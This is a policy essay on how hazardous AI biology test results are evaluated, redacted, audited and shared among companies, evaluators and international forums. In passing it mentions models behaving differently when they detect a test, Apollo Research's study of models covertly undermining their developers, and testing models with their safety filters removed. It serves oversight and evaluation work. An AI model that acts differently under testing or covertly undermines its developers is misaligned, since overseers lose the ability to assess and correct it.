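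The European Commission says the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The code also provides for independent external evaluators, with two exemptions, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives the dates when the underlying rules become enforceable.

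Neither the American laws nor the European code does much about specialised biological AI models. The state laws cover models "designed for generality of output", and a model trained only on genomes probably doesn't qualify. These laws let the developer of such a model publish or withhold test results without giving a reason, though a funder or journal may ask for one.

### How an evaluator handles a hazardous result

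An independent evaluator can test a model without relying on the developer's account of it. In a technical report, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes such assessments as a way to build confidence in safety claims, make the methods more independent and add expertise. It recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves its member companies a good deal of choice.

SecureBio, which tests models' biological abilities and safeguards before release, has published the principles it follows. They build on AEF-1, a standard SecureBio wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. The standard covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and the protection of sensitive information.

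SecureBio asks for a model as close as possible to the version customers will use. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to learn what the model could do if someone got past them. If SecureBio thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report.

SecureBio keeps control of the methods, the interpretation and the writing. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information for removal, but they cannot have results removed for being unfavourable. SecureBio separately withholds information hazards. It identifies them using BioTIER, an existing set of material that models should refuse to provide, or by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. It also states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

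That last statement is useful when, for example, a report gives a model's score but hides the area of biology that the test covered. If SecureBio says the hidden part does not change the overall risk rating, readers can rely on the rating without learning where the model is strongest. They still have to trust SecureBio, but SecureBio has less to gain from a reassuring answer than the developer does.

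Outside evaluators still have some incentive to please the companies they test, because they need money and continued access. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of testing and refuses payment for other projects. It discloses the funding or lack of it, never accepts payment that depends on the result, and does not let AI developers control its work. These rules address direct payment for a good result, but they can't entirely remove the worry that a harsh report might make a company choose another evaluator next time.

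SecureBio also keeps a private set of tasks that it shares with nobody outside, and compares a model's performance on these with its performance on the others. A large gap would suggest that the model had seen some of the questions before. Developers receive summary statistics but no answer keys for the private tests, so they cannot train a model to pass particular tasks.

### What government institutes can add

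Government institutes can help when a result is too sensitive for an ordinary public report. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models by agreement with developers. It makes sense to share a hazardous finding with a government body because it can warn the officials responsible for public health or DNA synthesis. One weakness is that the agreements are voluntary, so a developer can decline to make one.

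The institutes are also trying to agree on testing methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has published best practices for third-party evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it shifted its focus to the science of evaluation.

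According to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible about a test's purpose and methods, and use "selective disclosure" for the rest. They would withhold sensitive details of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, partly to prevent misuse and partly to keep test material out of later models' training data. SecureBio's practice is similar, so private and government evaluators already seem to agree on much of what a public report should contain, though they have more trouble agreeing with developers about who decides what goes in it.

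### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside testing has taken place shortly before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. The paper also considers such testing too narrow, because the risk depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere the model runs, and because a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Apollo, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, therefore wants "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's.

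In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly did the same. On 29 September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The voluntary accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). CNBC noted that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, what access they would have or to whom they would report.

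The word "or" also means that a company could keep its pledge by choosing either an auditor or an evaluator. An auditor might check only whether the company followed its own policy, while an evaluator might test the model and never see the policy in use.

Evaluators' right to publish soon became disputed. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies reportedly worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

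Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over full reports but did redact confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. A contract seen by Reuters barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

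It is understandable that Anthropic treats new evaluators differently, because an inexperienced team could misread a result or accidentally release hazardous information. But this is also a serious limitation, because a company that can approve a newcomer's report can block it, and the newcomer may be the evaluator with the fewest ties to the company. A fixed end date for the approval right would help, as would letting a government institute settle disagreements about hazards.

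The choice of evaluator raises similar doubts. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

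Anthropic has since widened access. On 15 October, it announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with other organisations.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He thinks it may well satisfy the White House accord, whose terms are less demanding.

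Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dispute alone might make other employees more cautious. Written permission to discuss safety matters with named evaluators would reduce uncertainty for both sides.

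None of this guarantees more scrutiny of biology. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is about the danger that AI models will covertly undermine their developers, and assessing that takes different expertise from judging a virology result. Its proposed method, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly, would still work well for biology. One such claim might be that the model gives novices little practical help even without its filters.

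### When "public safety" covers a trade secret

Sceptics can reasonably object that a company could label anything embarrassing or valuable a danger to the public. The same fact can be both commercially valuable and relevant to safety. For example, details of how a company trained a model in biology might interest competitors, attackers and anyone trying to judge the risk. One of Reuters' sources said that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

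The American laws also allow redactions for trade secrets, so a company can admit that it is protecting its business. This gives companies less reason to lie about why they redact than the objection implies. The temptation to cite public safety instead is mostly about reputation, because safety sounds more responsible than keeping information from competitors.

Readers could judge redactions better if companies labelled each one with its legal ground. They could see, for example, whether a company had redacted a report mostly to protect trade secrets or mostly to protect public safety. The laws require a justification for redactions but do not prescribe a format. New York's new office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it could ask for such labels without another law. The labels should stay general so that they don't reveal the hazard.

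Someone then has to check that the labels are true. An auditor could do this by reading a random sample of the redacted passages, so that fewer people learn what the rest contain. Suppose a company labels 40 redactions as protecting public safety, but four of them really protect trade secrets. An auditor who reads ten passages has about a 70% chance of finding at least one false label, and one who reads 20 has about a 95% chance. A company that knew about these checks would have good reason to label its redactions honestly. A single false label is harder to catch, since a sample of ten would miss it three times out of four.

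Penalties are a weaker deterrent. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The laws also excuse false statements made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances, and a company could often argue that it honestly thought a biology result was dangerous.

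Until the Illinois audits begin, the best available check is probably for an evaluator to read the redacted material and say publicly whether it changes the conclusion. Before testing starts, the evaluator's contract should guarantee the right to make that statement.

### Following one redacted finding

Suppose a large developer is preparing to release a model in March 2028. Its biology team finds that the model is better than most experts at solving one type of laboratory problem. The team knows the questions, answers, score and type of problem. It briefs the executives who will decide on the release.

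An outside evaluator that follows SecureBio's principles receives the model with and without its filters. It runs its own tests, including some the developer has never seen, and finds the same strength. It also finds that the filters miss some requests they should stop. The evaluator learns what the model can do, but may know little about how the developer trained it. The developer learns the model's overall scores on the evaluator's private tests without seeing the answer keys.

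The evaluator removes the type of laboratory problem from its draft because it is an information hazard. It then sends the draft to the developer, which asks for two more cuts. The evaluator agrees to cut a paragraph about the training method because it is confidential. It refuses to cut the finding about the filters, which is merely unfavourable, so it keeps the general conclusion and withholds the details of how the filters fail.

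The developer also chooses to brief a government institute, which learns the type of problem and can warn people who might need to strengthen other defences. Illinois officials do not automatically learn the type of problem. They can read the published, redacted report, and if the company already uses the model internally, they also receive a confidential summary of the risks from that use.

When the model comes out, the public learns that it performed above expert level in a biology test and that its filters are imperfect. Readers can compare the company's report with the evaluator's, which the company did not write. The company's report gives "public safety" as the reason for several missing passages. The evaluator's report states that the redactions in it do not affect its conclusion.

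In November, the company's auditor reads the full report in a locked room at the company's offices. The auditor finds that one of the passages withheld for public safety describes the training method, and records that the company gave the wrong reason. The company must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy within 30 days. By then the model has been on sale for about nine months, and a newer one may have replaced it.

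The company might also redact the auditor's criticism. It would have to describe and justify that redaction, and keep the full audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. But unless the auditor is allowed to speak publicly or the state obtains the original, readers would have only the company's explanation of what it removed.

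## Rules for sharing in international forums

The Illinois audit depends on one law that binds both the company and its auditor. No such law binds the members of an international forum, who work for different employers and answer to different governments. If one of them passes on a document, the others can do little except stop inviting that person.

Some members may not be free to follow a shared rule, even if they want to. A company scientist may have to keep information from competitors, a civil servant may have to show a document to her ministry, and an agency may have to release it under a public records law. Sending a document abroad could require an export licence, as the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier. Nobody overcame such obstacles in time to circulate a restricted version of the H5N1 papers.

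Members may also distrust one another, since states have been the main source of biological weapons threats. In the opinion piece *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith warns that without American leadership and funding, countries accused of running weapons programmes could gain influence over WHO. A government that shares this concern will hesitate to describe a new danger in detail to WHO's members.

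Redaction is harder when readers differ in expertise, because the same document can reveal too much to some and explain too little to others. A virologist may work out a missing step from a sentence that a diplomat would find harmless, while the diplomat may need a much fuller explanation before she can persuade a minister to act.

A forum also can't take back a document it has circulated, whereas an institution can close access to a file on its own computers when it realises that too many people can read it. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of passing the document on, the chance of at least one leak is about 22% with 25 recipients and 63% with 100.

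### From a promise in 2024 to rules in 2026

In its 2024 plans for the AIxBio Global Forum ("AIxBio" is shorthand for the overlap of AI and biology), NTI wrote that the Forum would need openness to engage other countries and build norms, but would also have to secure information that could help malicious actors. NTI promised to use the first meetings to seek a shared understanding of how to manage information hazards.

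The Forum soon had two working groups, one on safeguards for biological design tools and one on emerging risks and evaluations. Teran, a consultant writing for NTI, described their first meetings, which more than 50 experts attended on 25 September and 17 October 2024. The first group discussed recording details of how people use design tools, so that DNA suppliers could better judge a customer's intentions. The second wanted standard ways to evaluate AI models, including by third parties. She mentions no rules for hazardous information in her account.

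The AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025) contains no rules for sharing hazardous information. It calls on governments, industry and others to develop governance mechanisms and technical guardrails. Its signatories include experts from China, India, Nigeria, Europe and the United States. Members may have agreed on sharing rules privately, but people outside the Forum would have had no published rules to learn from.

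NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* describes a new group, introduced in August 2026, with much more specific rules. NTI convenes it with Concordia AI, the Chinese AI-safety organisation, and SecureBio provides technical advice. Participants come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States that develop or run tests of what AI can do in biology. The rules apply only to this group, so they don't fulfil NTI's promise for the Forum as a whole.

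### What participants may and may not share

The rules allow participants to present or discuss only information that has already been lawfully published or made available to the public. They also require any analysis of test methods to stay high-level and non-operational, meaning that it should not help anyone carry out the work.

Participants also must not share:

- the exact wording of prompts
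- ways to jailbreak a model or get past its safeguards
- weaknesses of particular models, or ways to attack them
- technical material or implementation details that are not public
- biological protocols, or advice on why an experiment is failing
- anything else that could materially increase the risk of biological or cyber misuse

Participants must follow both the two limits and the list, so they can't bring a laboratory protocol to a meeting even if it is lawfully public in a journal. The last item could also cover public facts that become dangerous when combined, as when the *Progressive* put together facts about the hydrogen bomb. But somebody would have to notice the danger first, and the rules give no test for a "material" increase in risk.

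Leaks are a harder case. If a newspaper reports a company's confidential test result, the article is public even though the test is not, and the rules do not specify whether participants may rely on the article to discuss the result.

The working group does not request or exchange non-public test questions, evaluation data, source code, model weights or login details. It also does not design biological experiments, certify anyone's tests, audit companies or decide whether a model is safe to release. Participants remain responsible for following the law and their own organisations' policies.

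People join by invitation. Anyone who works on these tests can contact NTI, which arranges a short call to learn about their work and judge whether they would fit. NTI says it will not ask for proprietary or sensitive information on that call. It does not publish the membership list.

Meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or which organisation the speaker belongs to. A company evaluator can therefore admit that a published test was badly designed without the remark being attributed to her employer. This protection may be imperfect in a small group, since outsiders could guess the source if only one member had run that kind of test.

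The Chatham House Rule does not protect against information hazards, because it hides the speaker's identity but leaves everyone free to repeat the information. NTI points out that the rule covers only attribution and does not authorise anyone to disclose what they must otherwise keep private. Under the group's rules, removing names does not justify sharing restricted material either.

Before the group circulates a document, someone reviews it for compliance with these rules. The rules don't name the reviewer or describe what happens if a participant breaks them. A biosecurity expert from outside the group would be a good choice, since people who test models may not notice when a harmless-looking comparison points to a weakness. The review can't prevent participants from disclosing something aloud in a meeting, so the group relies mainly on people knowing the limits before they speak.

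### What this makes possible

The group can still do useful work within these limits. Evaluators in the four jurisdictions have developed their methods with little technical contact, and two organisations can report different scores for what seems to be the same model. For example, one may have set the model's reasoning effort to "high" and the other to "max", and evaluators don't always report this setting. A reader might then attribute the different scores to the models rather than to how they were tested.

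Participants can compare published methods and work out which conditions evaluators must keep constant. They also plan a common reporting template and a classification of tests by what each can establish. For instance, a test of safeguards may show that a filter works under certain conditions, but not that the model behind it lacks dangerous abilities. NTI says the group will publish its findings on methods, voluntary reporting conventions and research priorities so that evaluators outside the group can use them.

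The most interesting plan is an exercise in which participants use the same published or hypothetical finding to decide on safeguards, deployment and release. If a Chinese evaluator would release the model and a British one would not, the group can try to find out why. The two evaluators may read the evidence differently, imagine different attackers or have different thresholds for acting. The exercise lets the group discover such disagreements before a real emergency.

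The restriction to public information probably also makes it easier for people to attend. Export controls generally exempt published research, and the group's rules bar any exchange of non-public "technical data or technology", terms also used in export-control law. An American company's lawyers would have more reason to object if its staff discussed confidential tests with Chinese evaluators. If the rules had allowed more sharing, fewer people with information to share might have joined.

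If a forum can discuss only published results, nobody can raise an unpublished one, however urgent. The published results may also be less alarming than the full set. Suppose evaluators run 100 tests, of which 20 have alarming results, and publish usable details of 72 reassuring tests but only five alarming ones. About 6% of the 77 tests the forum can examine are alarming, compared with 20% of all the tests. Better methods for comparing those 77 would not correct the bias.

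Participants can still say when there is too little published evidence to support a comparison, and describe a study that would settle it. Members may then run that study independently. The rules also give evaluators a reason to publish harmless details, such as the reasoning setting, because their colleagues cannot take account of anything they leave out.

### An alarming result arrives

Suppose a British evaluator finds in early 2027 that a popular open-weight model developed by a Chinese company can guide beginners through a stage of laboratory work that earlier models could not. The evaluator belongs to the working group, and so does a Chinese organisation that tests models from the same family.

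She would naturally ask the Chinese evaluators whether they have seen the same result, but she cannot do so at the next meeting because nobody has published it. Leaving out the model's name wouldn't help, since the finding would still be confidential.

Submitting her result to the group's exercise as a hypothetical case would be another way of anonymising it, even though the exercise allows invented findings. She could properly suggest a case about a model that helps beginners, provided she takes no details from her result, but colleagues might still wonder why she had suddenly become interested in the subject.

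Sharing the finding in a private conversation over coffee is no better. The group's rules cover meetings and materials, so they might not apply to the conversation, but her contract and the law would. She would also be disclosing a hazardous finding with no agreement about whom the other person may tell.

Her remaining way to bring the result into the group is to publish a short notice first, giving the model's version, the general type of test and whether the score was above expert level. Participants could then discuss the notice, but not her prompts or the stage of laboratory work. However, publishing an alarming result merely so that 20 or 30 specialists can talk about it would be a mistake, because the notice could draw attackers to the model before anyone had prepared.

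So the finding has to go elsewhere:

| Recipient | What the recipient could do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese developer | Confirm the result, stop distributing the model and change the next version | It may have no secure way to receive reports, and it can't repair copies that people have downloaded |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Check the test and brief British officials | It needs a suitable counterpart in China |
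| Other AI developers | Look for the same ability in their own models | The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement covers six companies, none of them Chinese |
| DNA suppliers and health agencies | Strengthen defences that do not depend on the model | They need to know roughly what kind of help the model gives |

She would normally report privately to the developer first. She would also tell the British institute, which can decide what to pass to suppliers and health officials. Communication between governments is the weakest part of this process. If the institute doesn't know whom to call in Beijing, the warning may reach China only through the developer, which has a commercial reason to play it down.

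Because the model is open-weight, the danger extends beyond Britain and China. A health ministry in Kenya or Peru might learn of it only when the evaluator publishes. The working group becomes useful again at that point, because its members can discuss whether her test measured the right ability, whether other published tests produced similar results and how they would each respond.

### How other bodies compare

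Other international bodies draw the line between public and private in different places.

| Body | Who takes part | What the public gets | Procedure for hazardous information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIxBio evaluation working group | Invited evaluators from four jurisdictions, with no published list | Findings on methods, reporting conventions and research priorities | Excludes it |
| AIxBio Global Forum | More than 25 industry leaders and biosecurity experts, some of them named | Statements, papers and recommendations | None found beyond the promise of 2024 |
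| Biological Weapons Convention meetings | Governments, with outside organisations as observers; participants listed | Live video of public sessions, and official documents | None found in accounts of the August 2026 session |
| Proposed science mechanism for the Convention | An open body for broad participation and a small reporting committee | Not yet settled; regular reports to member governments | None found in accounts of the proposal |
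| International network of government AI institutes | Ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU | Best practices for outside evaluators | Canada's institute advises "selective disclosure" in test reports |

The Forum has a broader membership than its evaluation group. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists members from India, Jordan, Singapore and an African genomics centre, as well as from Google DeepMind, Twist Bioscience and RAND. The list includes only people who wanted to make their participation public.

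#### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, is one of the more open international forums. Its working group on strengthening the treaty meets in public, and the United Nations (2026) broadcast its August session live. The secretariat posts successive drafts of the group's report online. Thirty non-governmental organisations and research institutes attended the 2025 annual meeting, and the UN published a list of all participants (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025).

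Openness suits a treaty whose members need to reassure one another, but if a delegate described an alarming test in a public session, everyone watching online would hear it too. Governments also negotiate in smaller, informal groups away from the cameras. This makes compromise easier, but these meetings have no particular protection against leaks.

Countries have been negotiating a new mechanism to advise the Convention on science and technology. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a hybrid that would combine an open-ended body for broad participation with a smaller reporting committee for focused technical work. Speakers at an event it held in August agreed that the mechanism should only advise. They discussed the chemical weapons treaty's scientific board as a model because its 25 members serve as individuals rather than as government representatives.

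The experts' independence would matter a great deal if the committee ever handled hazardous findings, since an expert who represented a government would probably have to report back to it. In February 2026 delegates debated whether a country or the mechanism's chair should choose the replacement when a committee member leaves. CBW Events, which reports on these meetings, noted that many delegations preferred the chair because letting a country choose made the experts look like government representatives. By August the negotiators had agreed on text under which member states would meet informally to decide on the replacement.

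The mechanism was still a draft in early December 2026. The working group had hoped to finish a year earlier, but CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recorded that the group's December 2025 session ended without a final report. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the secretariat calculated that 93.5% of the text was marked green (agreed) or yellow when the August 2026 session closed. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the last session for 7–11 December. The group is due to report to a review conference in 2027.

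Success is far from certain. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, was optimistic but warned that without an agreement the process risked "imploding". One remaining dispute is about sharing. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that some countries want easier access to biological materials, technology and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep their right to restrict transfers that could contribute to weapons. Any rule for withholding hazardous information would face the same disagreement.

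The BWC Ad Hoc Group, whose talks failed in 2001, drafted an agreement with an annex on confidential information, including information that inspectors might obtain on site. Those provisions were for inspections, but they show that governments were once willing to consider common rules for secrets within the treaty. The new reporting committee would be a natural place to revisit such rules, including who may read a sensitive submission and whether members may brief their governments.

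#### WHO, the AI institutes and the US–China channel

WHO's 2022 guidance on the responsible use of the life sciences advises countries and institutions but does not give them a forum for exchanging findings. Its definition of biosecurity covers data, skills and information as well as physical materials, so information hazards fall within its scope. WHO has built a self-assessment tool from the guidance, which UNIDIR says takes a country or institution through a series of steps to a risk score and a list of priorities. A country could use the tool to discover that its health ministry has nobody responsible for receiving sensitive warnings, but the tool does not provide a way to deliver them.

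The government AI institutes are better placed to do that, because they already test models and can talk to their own security officials. The Canadian institute's "selective disclosure" would work for a public report, but it doesn't specify what one institute should send privately to another. An institute may also have signed an agreement with a developer that limits what it can share.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is public, so its writers can warn every government that a type of risk is growing, but attackers can read it too. Such a review is better suited to conclusions that have already been checked than to findings that somebody needs to act on within a week.

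The AI channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could in principle be much faster. Two governments can exchange information that neither would release to a conference. To help in the British evaluator's case, the channel would have to accept a warning from a third country, cover biology as well as other AI dangers, and reach officials who can interpret a test result. Each government would also need some assurance that the other would use the warning for defence. That assurance is hard to give, because a description of what an AI model can do for an attacker may also be useful to a weapons programme.

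The dangers of openly released models are not confined to one country, and Goldsmith reasonably argues that the United States should not rule out exchanging intelligence on them with China. He also expects protests over shared standards for screening laboratory work, so a narrow exchange about dangerous capabilities might be an easier start.

### Closing the gap

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), some participants at a Washington roundtable in June 2025 wanted findings to be published openly and details too sensitive for an open meeting to be shared through protected channels. The AIxBio working group provides a version of the public route. The protected channels need named recipients, secure storage and rules about passing information on.

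The simplest improvement is for each government to name an official technical contact for communicating with other governments. The INHR/CNAS trilateral dialogue's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* proposes this, along with regular international sharing of information about threats. Concordia AI, IBBIS and other organisations from China, the United States, India and several European countries endorsed the recommendations, so the idea has some support on both sides of the US-China rivalry.

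Governments could also agree in advance on what should trigger a warning. RAND and NTI held a workshop for about 25 experts alongside the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants favoured "if–then" rules, which tie a measurable sign of danger to a response chosen beforehand. The AIxBio working group could help define these signs in public without discussing confidential results. One government could then tell another which agreed threshold a model had crossed, and the recipient would know what to do without seeing the test.

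Reporting findings against agreed thresholds seems the most practical place to start, because it requires sharing so little sensitive information. But it depends on somebody having foreseen the danger. A finding that fits none of the thresholds would still need a longer explanation.

#### A trusted secretariat

A small permanent secretariat could handle those cases. An evaluator would send it the finding, and its staff would check the evidence with a few specialists, then give each recipient only the information they needed. A DNA supplier might learn which kind of order to examine more carefully, while a health ministry would learn which defence to strengthen. The secretariat could also tell two evaluators that they held similar findings before either published, which would reduce the unilateralist's curse.

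IBBIS already does something similar with the Paraphrase Project's restricted files. Urgent warnings would be harder to manage than research data, though, because the staff would have days rather than months to decide whom to trust. They would also hold the most alarming results from several countries, which would make them an obvious target for spies.

A government that hosts an international forum might have to answer public records requests, and other countries might assume that its intelligence agencies could read the files shared there. A UN body would have more legitimacy but would probably be slow. NTI noted in 2024 that the UN's civil aviation agency takes about two years to develop a standard. An independent foundation could move faster, as long as no single government or company supplied most of its funding.

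#### Comparing results without revealing them

Participants in the Paris workshop also wanted privacy-preserving ways for AI and biosecurity specialists to share information. Secret sharing, an established technique, would let evaluators count how many of them had found a dangerous ability without disclosing which ones had.

Suppose three evaluators test the same model. Each records 1 if it crossed an agreed threshold and 0 if it did not, then splits that number into three random parts that add up to it:

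| Evaluator | Answer | Part sent to A | Part sent to B | Part sent to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 8 | −12 |
| B | 0 | 3 | −7 | 4 |
| C | 1 | −2 | 6 | −3 |
| Total | 2 | 6 | 7 | −11 |

Each evaluator adds up the parts in its own column and announces only the sum. The three sums are 6, 7 and −11, which add up to 2, so the group learns that two of the three tests crossed the threshold. A real system would use much larger random numbers, so that no one could infer anything about an answer from a single part.

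With only three evaluators, this method hides little. B knows that its own answer was 0, so it can infer from a total of 2 that A and C both found the ability. With ten evaluators, a total of 2 would reveal far less. The method also cannot stop an evaluator from lying, and the count is uninformative unless everyone ran comparable tests. The AIxBio working group is trying to make tests comparable, but its current rules would not let members exchange unpublished results, even in disguised form.

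#### Tiers, and who is left out of them

The proposal with the widest reach is tiered membership, in which everyone could attend general meetings, a smaller group could see redacted findings, and a few vetted specialists could examine the full evidence. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports that participants in the Paris workshop suggested a related approach, flexible "coalitions of the willing". A small group whose members trust one another can start work long before most governments agree on a text.

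The objection is that the inner tier would probably consist of countries that already lead in AI. Participants in the Paris workshop came from advanced industrial economies, and the evaluation working group covers four jurisdictions. An outbreak could start anywhere and would do the most harm where hospitals and laboratories are weakest. Countries outside the inner tier would bear much of the risk but have to rely on the members to tell them how large it is. They might reasonably suspect the members of protecting a commercial lead.

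WHO's members are negotiating over a similar grievance. They hope to complete a system by May 2027 in which countries would quickly share pathogens with pandemic potential and their genetic sequences, and would get fair and rapid access to the resulting vaccines and other products (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). A country that agrees to receive less information about AI hazards could likewise expect something in return, such as help with DNA screening or disease surveillance.

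Tiers of access would be easier to defend if they restricted evidence but not warnings. Every country could learn that a danger exists, how confident the specialists are and which defences to strengthen, while only the inner group saw the test itself. Countries outside that group could elect some of the specialists, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization's 193 members elect its smaller governing council. An elected virologist from Nigeria or Brazil could tell her government whether the evidence was real and whether the group had a good reason to withhold it, but not how to reproduce a result.
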